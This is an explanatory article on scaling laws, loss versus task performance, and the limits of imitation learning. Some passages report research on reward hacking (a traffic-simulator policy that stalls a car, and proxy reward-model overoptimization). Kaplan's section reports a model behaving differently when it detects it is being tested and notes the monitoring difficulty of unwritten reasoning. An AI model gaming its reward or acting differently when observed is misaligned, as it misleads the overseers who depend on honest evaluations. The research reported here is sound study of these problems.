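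## When lower training loss does not mean better task performance

Developers train a language model to predict text, but its users want answers, working code or a decent translation. The case for making the model larger is that more parameters lower the loss on held-out text like the training text. This should also lower the loss on the task's own text, such as the right answers to exam questions, which should in turn raise the task score. This reasoning can fail if the training text has little in common with the task, if the score depends on something the loss doesn't measure, or if the training objective is only a stand-in for what people want.

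### From loss to score

Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are correct. If a network gives each correct token probability p, its loss is −ln p per token, and it produces the whole answer with probability p¹⁰.

| Loss per token | Probability of each right token | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 0.36 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 0.11 | 90% | 35% |
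| 0.03 | 97% | 74% |

The loss nearly halves from the first row to the second, but on a 50-question test the model would get only about one more answer right. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that all-or-nothing scoring explains why many abilities seemed to appear suddenly at a certain size. When they rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, scores improved smoothly with size.

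Multiple-choice scores depend on the probabilities a network gives to the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose a small network gives the right option a probability of 0.20 and the most likely wrong option 0.10, while a larger network gives them 0.30 and 0.35. The loss on the right option falls from 1.61 to 1.20, but the larger network now picks the wrong option. Schaeffer and colleagues identified this in 2024 as a main reason why such scores are hard to predict.

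Even the layout of a question affects how well scale predicts loss and how accurately networks answer. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, compared ways of posing the exam questions in MMLU. When networks chose a letter, scale explained only 28% of the variation in loss, and the best accuracy was 82.0%. When they scored each answer's text as a continuation of the question, scale explained 68%, but the best accuracy fell to 57.7%. When they saw the options listed and scored each letter together with its text, scale explained 61%, and the best accuracy was 81.3%.

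### Do scaling laws predict ability?

In *AI Scaling Myths* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that scaling laws describe only how well a model predicts the next word, which hardly matters to users, who care about new abilities. Models had so far gained new abilities as they grew, but Narayanan and Kapoor knew of no regularity that would justify expecting this to continue.

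Some philosophers split the scaling hypothesis at the same point. Their weak version holds that loss keeps falling with scale, and their strong version adds that intelligent behaviour follows. Measurements of loss support only the weak version. (Branwen's weak and strong forms differ over something else, namely whether researchers must first invent new algorithms.)

Researchers can address this problem by measuring how loss relates to task scores. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a successful forecast of GPT-4's pass rate on a set of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. For Llama 3, Meta's researchers first fitted a formula that predicts the loss on correct answers from compute, then an S-shaped curve that converts this loss into accuracy. On a set of school science questions, this method extrapolated over four orders of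 magnitude of compute and only slightly underestimated the largest model's accuracy.

Held and colleagues used the same two steps. They fitted the curve from loss to accuracy on their own networks, and it also worked for three families of models from other developers.

Results across many tasks are more mixed. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024), Akshita Bhagia and colleagues used much smaller models to predict the accuracy of models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their predictions were within 2 percentage points on four tasks but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho reanalysed earlier results and found that only 39% of cases closely fit a simple scaling law. In the rest, scores were noisy, jumped suddenly, showed no trend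 or got worse.

These findings are compatible because the successful forecasts mostly concern tasks and question formats that researchers had selected for smooth behaviour. Developers can do the same for any test they already have, but not for an ability nobody has thought to test. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection therefore still holds for such abilities, even though new ones have kept appearing since they wrote.

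Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, 2024) trained networks of different sizes on the same data and found that those with equal loss got about equal scores on tasks. On some tasks, all the networks stayed near chance until their loss fell below about 2.2. These results suggest that size helps only by lowering the loss. However, Hong Liu and colleagues had found in 2022, using simplified artificial text, that the larger of two networks with the same loss could do better on later tasks.

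Extra training can lower a model's loss and still make it less useful. Jacob Springer and colleagues (*Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, 2025) compared two versions of a 1-billion-parameter model, one pretrained on 2.3 trillion tokens and the other on 3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned in the same way to follow instructions, the version with more pretraining scored over 2% lower on several standard tests. They attribute this to its weights having become more sensitive to change, so that fine-tuning did more damage to what the model had learned.

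### Tasks on which larger networks did worse

Ian McKenzie and colleagues ran a contest with cash prizes for tasks on which language models get worse as they grow. They published eleven of the entries in *Inverse Scaling* (2023).

In one of these, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether taking a bet was the right decision. A bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50 has an expected value of 0.1 × 50 − 0.9 × 100 = −$85, so taking it is a mistake even if the player wins. The prompt begins with ten solved examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost. The test question then describes a bad bet that won or a good bet that lost.

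The solved examples therefore fit two rules, calculating the expected value or simply checking whether the player won. Small networks learned neither rule and guessed. Pretraining had made larger networks better at picking up patterns from examples, but they picked up the easier rule, checking whether the player won, and scored below chance.

McKenzie and colleagues also found tasks where models repeated a familiar phrase instead of following the instructions. A model told to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word is more likely to write the usual ending if it has memorised the proverb well. In other tasks, models imitated common human errors in the training text or solved an easier problem that resembled the one they were given.

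Several of these trends later reversed. In *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues tested the eleven tasks on models of up to 540 billion parameters, trained with five times as much compute as those in the contest. As the models grew, scores fell and then rose again on six tasks, and were still falling on four. They suggest that medium-sized networks can do only the easier, misleading task, while the largest can also do the real one. GPT-4 later answered Hindsight Neglect perfectly, according to its technical report.

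Many failures of this kind were temporary, and performance improved again in larger models. But a developer whose largest model does worse on a task than its smaller ones cannot tell in advance whether an even larger model would do better.

A larger model can answer more questions correctly and still do worse on a task that penalizes wrong answers. Lexin Zhou and colleagues (*Larger and More Instructable Language Models Become Less Reliable*, 2024) compared older and newer models from three families. The newer, larger ones got more questions right, but they also gave wrong answers to questions that earlier models had avoided. Suppose a small model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines to answer 40, while a large one gets 55 right and 45 wrong. If a right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one and a declined question counts as zero, the small model scores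 20 and the large one 10.

Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Aryo Gema and colleagues asked models to count two pieces of fruit in questions padded with irrelevant probabilities, and some models did worse when they reasoned for longer. The experiment varied the compute used per answer, not the size of the networks.

### Which gaps close with scale

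An average score can also hide uneven progress. Held and colleagues measured this by dividing the loss on one kind of text by the loss on another and fitting

G(F) = γF^Δβ

where G is the ratio of the losses, F is compute, γ sets the starting ratio and Δβ is the difference between the two rates of improvement. If the first kind of text starts with the higher loss, a negative Δβ means that the gap is closing. They trained 255 Transformers, 85 on each of three collections of text, with 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations. Network size and data grew together, so the results describe scale in general and not the parameter count alone.

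Gaps between the academic subjects in MMLU mostly closed. For models trained on a mix of web pages and machine-written rephrasings, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 bits per byte on science and engineering questions and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions. The ratio of humanities loss to science and engineering loss fell from 1.29 to 1.03, or about 11% for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, another tenfold increase would bring the ratio to 0.92, making the humanities loss the lower of the two. The formula can therefore describe a closing gap, but it cannot show that the losses will level off at the same value.

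The training text still mattered. When models were trained only on filtered web pages, the humanities gap shrank only from 21% to 12%. Held and colleagues point out that web pages contain little sound legal or philosophical writing.

The results were different for varieties of English. With more compute the loss fell for all of them, but the gap from American English narrowed slightly for Canada, barely changed for Singapore and widened for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. On one collection, Singaporean and Nigerian English started within a percentage point of each other, but by 10²⁰ operations they were about 2% and 5% behind American English. Across ten varieties, the rate of improvement correlated strongly (0.82 to 0.84) with the number of English speakers online in each country when researchers gathered the samples. A plausible reason is that subjects share a lot of general knowledge, whereas local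 usage appears mainly in text by local writers, so scaling up helps little if the training data includes few of them.

Held and colleagues also tracked models' answers to questions about risky behaviour. Tendencies related to capability and influence increased during pretraining, while adversarial ones did not.

### Choosing text to suit the task

The loss on one collection of text usually predicts the loss on another quite well. David Brandfonbrener and colleagues (*Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, 2024) found that pairs of losses follow

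L₁ = K(L₀ − E₀)^κ + E₁

where L₀ and L₁ are the two losses, E₀ and E₁ are their floors, and K and κ are fitted constants. The curves remained accurate at 20 times the compute used to fit them.

Prasanna Mayilvahanan and colleagues (*LLMs on the Line*, 2025) compared models that differed in one respect at a time to find out what determines the curve relating pretraining loss to task loss. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve. Changing the network's size, changing the optimiser's settings or replacing a Transformer with the recurrent Mamba design made little difference. A larger network therefore moves further along the same curve, and a developer has to change the data to get a lower task loss at the same pretraining loss.

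*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a study from Apple, shows how much a model can gain from training data chosen to resemble its target tasks. The researchers started with more than 14,000 sample questions from standard tests. A program turned each question, and each of 10 million web documents, into a list of numbers that reflects its content. It then ranked the documents by similarity to each question and scored each document by its best rank for any question. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognise high-scoring documents and used it to filter the whole collection. To keep the evaluation fair, they used only the tests' training questions and removed web text that overlapped with the questions used for evaluation.

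The researchers trained over 500 models with 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations. To reach the same accuracy as models trained on matched text, models trained on text from a strong existing filter needed 2.1 times as much compute, and models trained on unfiltered text needed 4.7 times as much. Under Chinchilla's rule for splitting compute between size and data, using 2.1 times as much compute means making both the network and its training text about 45% larger. Models trained on text matched to the ten evaluation tests did best on those tests but lost some broader ability. Models trained on text matched to 39 other tests did at least as well on the original ten as models trained with the existing filter.

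Larger training runs needed looser filtering. The best choice was to keep the top 3% of the text at 10²⁰ operations and the top 30% at 10²³, though 10²³ is beyond the largest runs in the main experiments. This is probably because a small network has to use its limited capacity on the most relevant text, while a larger one soon learns that text and then gains more from variety. A shortage of text does not explain the difference. One of the collections held 24 trillion tokens, so its top 3% is 720 billion, more than the roughly 580 billion needed at 10²³ operations under Chinchilla's rule.

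### When the objective is a stand-in

Reinforcement learning makes it easy to reward the wrong thing. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Alexander Pan, Kush Bhatia and Jacob Steinhardt trained networks of different sizes to control a car joining a motorway in a traffic simulator. They wanted short journey times but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the car merge. Larger ones learned to stop it on the slip road, which kept the average speed high because merging slows the other cars, but meant that the stopped car never arrived. If 19 cars drive at 100 km/h and one stands still, the average is 95 km/h, higher than if all 20 slow to 80 km/h.

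Developers of language models also use a stand-in for what people want. People compare pairs of answers, a network called a **reward model** learns to predict their preferences, and the language model (the **policy**) then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the policy is trained this way for too long, it produces answers that the reward model scores too highly.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Asking people to judge every stage would have been expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled pairs of answers, and they trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then trained the policy only on a proxy's scores and used the gold model's scores to measure the real quality of its answers.

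They tried two ways of optimising. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and keeps the one the proxy rates highest. In reinforcement learning, the policy's weights change. In both cases d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from where it started. The gold score R, counted from zero at the start, followed

- R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling
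- R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

Here α measures how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors start to matter. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score under best-of-n sampling peaks at 1.0 when d = 2. The divergence for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, so d = 2 means choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from about 22,000 gives d = 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75, while the proxy's score keeps rising.

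Enlarging the proxy reward model lowered β, so optimisation could go further before doing harm. In the invented example, lowering β to 0.20 would raise the peak to 1.25 and move it to about 1,400 answers. But reward models of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

The policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, and its gold score peaked at about the same distance. It did not exploit the proxy more, though the traffic experiment suggested that it might. The comparison covers only two sizes, and the traffic simulator's reward was wrong from the start, however little the network optimised it. Still, both experiments show that a larger policy does not repair a faulty objective. Enlarging the network that defined the objective did help, provided it had enough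 human judgements (or, here, simulated ones) to learn from.

### The dispute over perplexity

The relation between loss and ability became a policy question in late 2026. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far they develop their models, based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not pass a limit until they had reached an agreed milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*.

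OpenAI measures log-perplexity, another name for the average loss per token, on private computer code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began with a model at about 0.76. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. He argues that tests of particular skills go out of date within a few years, whereas log-perplexity has been informative since GPT-2.

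Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that.

Pachocki's account partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, since models kept gaining abilities as the loss fell. But he also says that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the dates alone do not show that lower loss caused the mathematical results, and that much else was improving at the same time.

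Pachocki concedes that perplexity has four weaknesses as a measure. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task. It misses progress outside pretraining, especially in models' ability to reason in writing before answering. Nobody knows the lowest achievable perplexity, so a small improvement near it could represent a large gain in ability. Microsoft avoided the comparison problem in one case by testing its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's own code with the same tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, which Microsoft puts close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol.

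Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

He mainly objects that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds after pretraining. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the figures behind this objection in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The capability score in this table is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests.

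| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279 on Anthropic's data, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss "tends to give a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound".

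Pachocki could reply that reinforcement learning only draws out abilities that pretraining has already created. The table fits that view too, since a better base model can improve the results of later training. But a company that wants to limit what its models can do needs to know how much ability reinforcement learning will draw out, and at a loss of about 0.90 that amount varied by 22 points.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily make the loss look worse than it needs to be. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining, add a second objective, or switch to text diffusion. These changes wouldn't necessarily weaken the finished product, and customers don't pay for pretraining loss. Making a model look worse on capability tests is harder, because the company would have to sell a weaker product or lie about the results.

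His remaining objection is that limiting pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flawed reward in even one can encourage bad behaviour. Larger base models also seem to generalise better from alignment training. According to 机器之心, automated audits of four Claude models post-trained together gave misalignment scores (lower is better) of 3.19, 3.10, 2.79 and 2.67, from the smallest base model to the largest.

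Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The largest of the four models, Fable 5.2, was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested, and it may have behaved better for that reason. He also accepts that as their loss falls, models can do more without written reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor, although the monitoring models improve as well. He would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after training, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

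## Copying a behaviour and solving the problem behind it

In pretraining, a language model learns to reproduce what people wrote. Imitation learning does the same with actions, training a network to output what a demonstrator did in a given situation. Some critics of scaling object that reproducing a behaviour is not the same as solving the problem behind it. They argue that a larger network is only a better copier, and that size cannot make up for an objective that rewards copying.

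### The critique, premise by premise

1. Training rewards matching outputs. If the demonstrator took action a in situation s, the loss is −ln p(a | s), where p is the probability that the network gives to that action. Nothing in the formula depends on how the network arrived at it.
2. Many different internal procedures produce the same outputs on the training cases, and they all get the same loss.
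3. A larger network can match the outputs more closely, but it has room for bad procedures as well as good ones. Size therefore does not select the procedure that solves the problem well.
4. So a larger copier may still fail when circumstances change, and it has no reason to outperform its demonstrator.

The first premise is true by definition, and the second is true of any finite set of examples. Only the third is in dispute. If training favours simple procedures, varied data may lead it to a good one without any explicit reward, as in Branwen's example of a network that learns to add. This depends mainly on whether solving the problem is also the easiest way to match the data.

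The fourth step has some independent support, because small mismatches accumulate in long tasks. A network that agrees with its demonstrator 99% of the time has a 37% chance of following the same path for 100 steps, and a 0.004% chance for 1,000 steps. Once it departs, it may face situations that no demonstration covered, like a learner driver who has only watched a car stay in its lane. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell showed in 2010 that the total penalty from such errors can grow with the square of the number of steps. A larger network may make fewer mistakes, but making it larger does not add demonstrations of how to recover from them.

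### A lookup table that satisfies the case for scaling

In *Some Arguments Against Strong Scaling*, Joar Skalse (2023) collected arguments of this kind, though he was not convinced by all of them and thought human-level AI might well arrive either soon or late. He was responding to a popular argument that next-word prediction is "AI-complete", meaning that a system that did it well enough could solve any other AI problem, since any question can be posed as text to continue. Language models get steadily better at prediction as they grow, so on this view enough growth should produce general intelligence.

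Even GPT-1 predicted the next word more accurately than people, but it could not answer questions like a person. "Well enough" must therefore mean far more accurately than people, and the argument works only if models eventually become that accurate. Skalse points out that a lookup table would also become that accurate. The table stores every passage in its training data with the word that most often came next, and for any other passage it gives all words the same probability. With enough text and storage, its loss would fall as low as any network's.

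Nobody could build a useful lookup table. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible passages of ten tokens. Even if only one in 10²⁰ made sense, the table would need about 10²⁷ entries, while Chinchilla's training text had only about 10¹² tokens.

Anyone arguing for scaling therefore has to show that performance improves fast enough with realistic amounts of data and compute. Skalse thought it unclear whether language models met that condition. Defenders can now cite scaling laws, which give a measured rate of improvement, but only for the loss. The table also shows how much depends on inductive bias. It has the same objective as a language model and unlimited size, but it learns nothing about one passage from a similar one.

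### Learning to copy odd numbers

In another of his examples, a fully connected network receives a number in binary and has to output the same number. Suppose it has eight inputs connected directly to eight outputs, which makes 64 weights and 8 offsets, and it trains only on odd numbers. Odd numbers in binary always end in 1. Each output has its own weights, so training can get the last digit right by raising that output's offset until it gives 1 whatever the input. The trained network will typically output 7 (00000111) when given 6 (00000110).

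The 72-parameter network fails even though its training loss is almost zero. Adding hidden units would not help, because no training example ends in 0. A network built to apply the same rule to every digit would probably get the answer right with only two parameters, a weight and an offset, because the other seven digits do include zeros.

Skalse uses the example to distinguish memorising from understanding. Roughly, a system has memorised a problem if it gives right answers only on inputs like those it was trained on, and understands it if it gives reasonable answers to any input. A child who knows that multiplying by 0 gives 0, and that multiplying a single digit by 11 repeats the digit, can do fairly well on a test without knowing how to multiply. For language models, he found evidence on both sides. GPT-3 could play chess but not solve a small maze described in words. But researchers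 could edit a model so that it consistently treated the Eiffel Tower as being in Rome, which suggests that the model held more than a list of memorised sentences.

The maze is no longer good evidence about the best models, since GPT-6 Astra can work out the rules of unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3. The distinction between copying a behaviour and solving the problem behind it still matters, because we can't tell which a model is doing from a test whose questions resemble its training data.

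### Word prediction and Shah's reply

His broadest argument is that a language model learns to write text that would be unsurprising on the internet, which is a different task from doing research or planning a military operation. He questions whether skill at one should bring skill at the other. People have often been wrong about which abilities go together. Tree search turned out to be enough for a program to beat any human at chess, though many had assumed it would need abstract concepts such as control of the centre.

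Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, replied in the comments that some text on the internet records people reasoning, forming hypotheses and analysing experiments. He argued that the simplest program for predicting such text would plausibly reproduce the reasoning, and that people could then chain those steps together to make scientific progress.

Shah also argued that several other objections would count equally against humans. Most people can learn chess but could not fold a protein, even if someone described the rules to them, and nobody concludes that they have merely memorised chess. The word-prediction argument could be applied to humans too. Brains learn to repeat actions that led to rewards such as food and sex, which have little to do with physics, yet some humans do physics. Shah held that if an argument leads to a false conclusion about people, it should not change anyone's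 opinion of neural networks.

Skalse answered that a brain is not a blank network trained by gradient descent, so a claim about what gradient descent tends to find may hold for networks but not for brains. Animals also learn to find food and mates, but they don't do physics. A language model might learn an enormous collection of shallow rules that together produce convincing text, rather than the simplest program that predicts text.

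Shah's reply counts against the stronger form of these arguments. Humans prove that a learner can acquire an ability that its rewards did not specify, but not that a language model will. The example of animals suggests that the outcome also depends on the learner and its experience, and that the objective alone does not determine whether a learner acquires such an ability.

The gap between brains and language models may also be smaller than it looks. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, draws on predictive coding, a neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections in ways that would have improved the prediction. If the theory is right, learning by prediction has already produced general intelligence in humans, though humans also inherit brain structure and act on the world.

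### Why predicting an expert can be harder than being one

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that predicting text requires much more than imitating the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors. The writer of "8,633 = 89 × 97" only had to multiply, but a model given "8,633 =" has to factorise to predict "89". There are 21 two-digit primes, so a model that assigns them equal probability has a loss of ln 21, or 3.04 nats, on that factor. A model that can factorise, and has learned that the smaller prime comes first, has a loss near zero.

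Much ordinary text has the same asymmetry. Researchers learn a result by running the experiment, but a model has to predict it from the description of the method. A writer may spend hours on a paragraph that the model must predict one token at a time, with a fixed number of layers for each. The model also has to predict which mistakes people make, and an actor who could anticipate all of somebody's mistakes would not be as prone to error as that person. Yudkowsky concludes that nothing limits a predictor to the intelligence of the people whose text it predicts, and that its task is harder than being a human.

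Commenters on the essay accepted the first conclusion more readily than the second. "Being a human" has no natural ceiling either, since a more intelligent person could do better at most of what people try to do, yet the essay compares near-perfect prediction with ordinary human performance. Yudkowsky endorsed a narrower reading, in which the objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level.

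That reading rebuts the claim that human-written text must limit a model to human ability, but it does not show how capable a real network will become. If one token in a billion comes from lists of factorised numbers, learning to factorise lowers the average loss by only about 0.000000003 nats, and a network of limited size will use its capacity on more common patterns first. A larger network can learn rarer ones, so size matters under this argument. But a model that has learned to predict errors will also reproduce them when it continues careless text, so someone must still get it to use its ability to give correct answers.

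### Imitating players of Atari and NetHack

Experiments with games can measure how close a network gets to the expert it copies. In *Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning in Single-Agent Games* (2023), Tuyls, Madeka and colleagues trained networks of many sizes to imitate expert programs. The networks had between 1,000 and 5 million parameters for eight Atari games, and between 200,000 and 200 million for NetHack, a long dungeon game with randomly generated levels. The NetHack expert was AutoAscend, a program of hand-written rules.

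In both settings, the loss fell along a power law as compute grew, with network size and data in balance. Networks that copied the expert more closely also scored higher in the game, up to the expert's own score. In seven of the eight Atari games, the networks reached that score and the fitted curves levelled off there.

In NetHack the largest forecast run used 55 billion recorded moves. These are average scores for one type of character.

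| Player | NetHack score |
|---|---|
| Earlier imitation with a Transformer | 1,974 |
| Best earlier network trained on recordings alone | 4,504 |
| Scaled-up imitation | 7,784 |
| Imitation followed by reinforcement learning | 10,588 |
| AutoAscend, the demonstrator | 17,274 |

Scaling up nearly quadrupled the earlier Transformer's score, but Tuyls and colleagues expect the score to level off well below the expert's. One likely reason is that the network doesn't receive all the information the expert uses, and extra parameters can't supply it. The expert, AutoAscend, tracks events over thousands of steps and checks its inventory, and networks predicted its moves better when they received a longer history and the inventory.

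The best network size for copying also differed from the best size for playing. For 40 billion moves, the formula fitted to the loss gave a best size of 138 million parameters, while the one fitted to the score gave 32 million. Another fitting method gave similar growth rates for the two, so the gap may be partly due to the fitting method.

### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023 many developers hoped to match ChatGPT cheaply by training smaller open models on its answers. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tried this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), using models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters and up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. The results looked excellent at first, with crowdworkers rating about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

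On tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, however, the models were no better than before, and some were worse. They had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the model did so 13% of the time before imitation training and 81% after. The share of answers in an authoritative tone, whether or not the content was right, rose from 57% to 98%.

The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. The targeted data consisted of about 6,000 questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of the test.

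| Training on ChatGPT's output | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Targeted questions | 22 | 27 |
| ChatGPT itself | 31 | 31 |

Results improved steadily with larger base models but not with more broad imitation data, so Gudibande and colleagues recommend improving the base model. But on this test, targeted imitation improved results more than moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters did. They also treat size as a stand-in for a base model's general quality, which depends on its pretraining data too.

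The experiment is good evidence that people can mistake copied style for copied ability. It is weaker evidence against copying in general, because the better base models had themselves learned by predicting human text, only with about a thousand times as much of it. A model can match a small set of conversations fairly well by changing its tone, but it needs knowledge to match a large part of the internet.

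### Copying a chess engine's judgement

Chess engines choose moves by searching through possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network could reproduce the result of that search without searching. They took positions from 10 million online games and had the engine Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move. The network learned to predict those 15 billion estimates. To choose a move, it rates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest.

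| Player | Parameters | Rating in a shared tournament | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 million | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer | 136 million | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer | 270 million | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, the teacher | – | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The largest network also reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans. Memorised positions cannot explain this, since almost every game soon reaches a position that is not in the training data, and the training data included only 1.33% of the puzzle positions. The network must have learned something general about chess from matching outputs alone, so the critique is wrong if it implies that networks trained to copy only memorise.

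The teacher was still 412 points ahead, which gives the network an expected score of about 9% against it. Each doubling of size added roughly 60 points between the two smaller networks and 40 between the two larger ones. Ruoss and colleagues do not know whether further scaling would close the gap or whether a new design would be needed.

The network can copy Stockfish's judgements accurately and still fail to win a game it should win. When Stockfish finds a forced win, it reports the number of moves to checkmate, but the researchers recorded every such case as a 100% chance of winning. In an overwhelming position, many moves therefore look equally good to the network. It has no memory of its earlier moves, so it may start one winning plan, switch to another and end up with a draw. The researchers got round this by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top moves in such positions.

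They also compared training objectives in networks of 9 million parameters. Networks that predicted the value of every move solved 83.3% of a set of puzzles, while those that only copied Stockfish's chosen move solved 65.7%. But rating every move yields about 29 training examples per position instead of one, and most of the difference disappeared when the networks trained on equal amounts of data. The scores are therefore only limited evidence that learning what makes a move good works better than learning which move to play.

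### Outplaying the players in the training data

A network can sometimes outperform everyone it was trained to copy. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained Transformers with 50 million parameters on the moves of online chess games, excluding all players above a chosen rating. The networks with cutoffs of 1,000 and 1,300 both played at a level of around 1,500.

This happened only at a low temperature, a setting that controls how a network chooses among its predictions. At a temperature of 1, the network picks each move as often as it predicts that players would. Near zero, it almost always plays the most probable move. Suppose three players each find the only good move in a position 60% of the time, and otherwise each makes a different blunder. At a temperature of 1, a network that copied all three perfectly would also play the good move 60% of the time. Near zero, it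 would play that move almost every time, as if the players had voted, because the other 40% is split among their blunders.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues proved that in their simplified setting a perfect copy at a temperature of 1 cannot beat the best of its demonstrators, because its expected score is the average of theirs. At a low temperature it can beat them all, provided their errors differ. If most players make the same mistake, the copy will make it too. The network trained on players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them. The moves in its training data were less varied, which the researchers think explains the failure.

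The same theory covers experts who are good at different things. If one player understands openings and another endgames, the vote can combine their strengths. A language model trained on the writing of doctors and engineers could likewise contain more knowledge than any one of them has. But a vote can only choose moves that somebody was already likely to play. The researchers say their result shows that errors were removed and is not evidence of new abstract reasoning. All their networks were the same size, so added parameters did not cause the improvement.

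Voting also helps explain why the Atari networks stopped at their expert's level. Each game had only one demonstrator, so the mistakes of different players could not cancel out.

### Go networks that copied people and Go networks that tried to win

Go allows a more direct comparison, because researchers have trained the same network both ways. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained a 13-layer network on 30 million positions to predict the move that a human player chose. It was right 57% of the time. They then copied its weights into a second network and trained that one by having it play against earlier versions of itself, making the moves it had played more probable after a win and less probable after a loss. The second network had the same number of parameters as the first and won more than 80% of the games between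 them.

Copying human moves was still useful in the full program, AlphaGo, which combined its networks with a search through possible continuations. The network that copied people worked better for suggesting moves to the search than the one that won more games. The researchers presume that this is because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while training to win concentrates on a single best one. Larger networks trained to copy people also predicted human moves more accurately, and small gains in accuracy made AlphaGo much stronger.

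The next system, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network by self-play and another of the same design on human games, each for three days.

| Training | Professionals' moves predicted | Error in predicting who won |
|---|---|---|
| Human games | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play | 49.0% | 0.177 |

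The self-play program was beating the one trained on human games within 24 hours. By the end of training, its network was better than the other program's at predicting which professional would win a game, even though it was worse at predicting the moves they would play.

Yet AlphaGo Zero learns by copying as well. In each position it runs 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by its network, and this search produces a set of move probabilities π that is usually better than the network's own set p. Training then minimises

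(z − v)² − Σ π ln p

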